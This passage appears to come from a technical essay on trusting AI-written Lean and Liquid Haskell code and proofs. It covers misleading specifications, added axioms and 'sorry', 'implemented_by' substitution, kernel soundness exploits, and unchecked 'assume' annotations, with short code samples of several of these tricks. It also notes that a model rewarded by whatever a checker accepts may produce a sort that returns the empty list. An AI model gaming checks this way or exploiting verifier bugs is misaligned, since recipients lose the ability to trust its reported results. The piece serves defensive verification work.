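| In order, with the same length and the same set of numbers | Turn [1,1,2] into [1,2,2] |
| In order, and a rearrangement of the input | None |

The last version adds the condition `(sort xs).Perm xs`, where `Perm` means "is a rearrangement of". For lists of numbers, this leaves exactly one possible result. It still doesn't limit running time, so a program that tried every arrangement until it found a sorted one would pass. If the list held customer records sorted by name, two customers with the same name could also swap places.

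A hostile author would look for a weak specification, but an honest model may also write a sort that returns the empty list if its training rewards whatever the checker accepts. The defence in both cases is for someone to ask what the worst program is that would still pass, which is easier to answer for sorting than for most programs.

### Statements that mean something else

The same trouble affects mathematics. Xena Project gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem, which compiles:

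```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is harmless, since Lean won't accept a proof of a false statement. An error that makes a statement too easy to prove is worse, because Lean will accept the proof.

A reader who knows Lean can usually spot such an error if the definitions are familiar, but the definitions may run to thousands of lines. A system from the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, and stating that theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions for the sporadic groups. Of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but readers can easily take "comes with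 Lean code" to mean "proved in Lean".

*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that faithfully translating ambiguous mathematical prose into a formal language is harder than the halting problem, and that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not follow the argument in its paper. The criticism is aimed at using a Lean proof as evidence that a written proof is correct. It matters less to someone receiving code, who does not need the formal proof to match the model's explanation as long as the formal statement is the one they wanted.

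So the recipient should write the statement, or at least read it closely, before the model starts. Lean's comparator tool takes the recipient's file, which states the theorem without a proof, and checks that the model's file proves the same theorem under the same definitions.

### Added axioms and skipped proofs

Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that stands for any missing proof. An author can also declare a new axiom:

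```
axiom shortcut : False

theorem silly : 2 + 2 = 5 := shortcut.elim

#print axioms silly
```

The file compiles, but its last line reveals the trick by listing every axiom the proof depends on, directly or through other definitions, in this case `shortcut`. A use of `sorry` appears in the list as `sorryAx`, even if it is in a lemma several files away. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, so a recipient can reject any proof that depends on others.

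The recipient should allow those three in any combination. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a one-line theorem that used two of them in Lean 4.35.0 and all three in 4.36.0. A library proof that the theorem depends on had changed, though nobody had edited the theorem's own file.

Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, built seven small files to test what each kind of check finds. All seven compile. One is honest and the other six are tricks, most of which appear to show that 2 + 2 = 5:

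| Trick | Files | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading definitions | 3 | Only reading the statement and its definitions |
| An added axiom or a placeholder | 2 | The list of axioms |
| Telling Lean not to send the proof to the kernel | 1 | Running the kernel again on the compiled result |

The recipient has to run these checks with a separate program, because Lean files can redefine commands and a malicious file could fake a clean list of axioms.

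Programs allow one more trick that the list of axioms does not reveal. Lean lets an author replace the code that runs without changing the code that the proofs describe:

```
def dump (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

@[implemented_by dump]
def sort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := xs.mergeSort
```

Any theorem about this `sort` is about `mergeSort`, a correct sorting function from Lean's library, but the compiled program calls `dump` and returns the empty list. The feature is meant to let library authors substitute faster code, and Lean doesn't check that the substitute does the same thing. Mathematicians can ignore it because they don't run their proofs, but anyone who receives programs has to ban it in delivered code, along with the similar feature for calling C.

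### Bugs in the kernel

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple procedure on whole numbers. It used no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it because of a bug. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the bug to how the kernel handles a data type that contains itself inside another type, as a tree may contain a list of trees. The kernel rewrites such a definition in a simpler form before checking it. The rewriting dropped some arguments, so the kernel never checked their types. An ill-typed argument among those dropped was enough to prove False.

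Lean's front end would have caught the bad argument, but the "disproof" used Lean's metaprogramming features to send the definition straight to the kernel. Some people proposed restricting those features. De Moura rejected the idea because the elaborator is untrusted by design and an attacker could write the compiled files directly anyway. The developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a short version of the exploit.

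The file also passed nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, but only because the version in use had an unrelated bug of its own. Lawrence Paulson, who built the rival proof assistant Isabelle, took this as evidence against Lean's approach of storing proofs for other programs to recheck (*Why is it all in the kernel?*, 2026). He knew of no case in which a second checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later de Moura had several such cases. An OpenAI researcher had used a security-specialised AI to search the official kernel for bugs, and nanoda rejected every exploit it found.

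Lean now comes with four extra kernels, and the command `lake check --paranoid` runs them all. One of them is con-leche, whose proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker. Bugs in Lean's compiler or runtime could still undermine it. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes one such bug. An error in how Lean's runtime cut up strings made Lean appear to accept a nonsensical short proof of the theorem, although the kernel's logic was not at fault. To guard against such bugs, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and a verification tool to prove that the Rust version implements the same algorithm.

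Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. But the Collatz file shows how an author could do so deliberately, and that models can help. Core Lint has had far less scrutiny than Lean. A public collection contains 36 checkers for Lean, while GHC's developers deleted the only stand-alone checker for Core along with External Core.

### Who writes the specification

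Better models make proofs easier to write, but the specification must still describe what somebody wants the program to do. For `sort`, that takes a few lines. For `deletePost`, it takes formal rules for who may delete which posts. A whole online shop would need hundreds of such rules, many of which the owner has never stated.

A model can draft the specifications. In *VERINA*, Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested this on 189 small programming tasks in Lean. The best model wrote a specification that allowed all the right results and no wrong ones for only about half the tasks. Current models should do much better, but the recipient would still need to read each draft with the empty list in mind. Reading the specification is less work than reading the program only when the specification is shorter. It often is for sorting, compression or cryptography, but often isn't for a web page.

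Lean's kernel checks terms, but its compiler then translates the program into machine code without a proof that the translation is correct. De Moura hopes to verify parts of that compiler. Until then, the compiler is part of the trusted base of any program written in Lean.

### Liquid Haskell, between types and proofs

A recipient who wants more than Haskell's types but less than full proofs can use Liquid Haskell. It lets a programmer attach conditions to ordinary types, in comments that GHC ignores:

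```
{-@ readAt :: xs:[a] -> {i:Int | 0 <= i && i < len xs} -> a @-}
```

This requires the position `i` to lie inside the list. Liquid Haskell, a GHC plugin, reads GHC's Core, works out which conditions must hold at each call, and passes them to an automatic solver. If the program has just tested that `i` is in range, the solver can prove the condition on its own. If it hasn't, Liquid Haskell reports an error. Conditions like this could prevent the out-of-range array writes that Core Lint accepts.

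Liquid Haskell can also rule out both of the faulty pure functions from earlier. If `sort` is required to preserve the length of its input, Liquid Haskell rejects the version that returns the empty list. It rejects `total` because by default it requires every function to terminate. That requirement also protects its other results. *Refinement Types for Haskell* (Vazou, Seidel and colleagues, 2014) showed that in a lazy language, a value that loops can make the solver's conclusions false. In the paper's tests on more than 10,000 lines of existing Haskell libraries, the tool proved that 96% of recursive functions terminate, with fewer than two lines of termination hints per hundred lines of code.

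The solver handles conditions on order, length and sets of elements well, and together these reach the third row of the sorting table. To rule out the program that turns [1,1,2] into [1,2,2], the specification must also count how often each element occurs. Liquid Haskell can express this too, but the author may have to supply more of the proof. Programmers can also write proofs by hand in Liquid Haskell, as they would in Lean.

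With Liquid Haskell, the recipient has to trust more software than with Lean, because it doesn't produce a proof that a small kernel can recheck. A bug in the plugin or the solver could let a bad program through. Liquid Haskell also lets code skip some checks. The keyword `assume` makes it accept a condition without checking, and `lazy` turns off the termination check for a function. A recipient can search delivered code for both.
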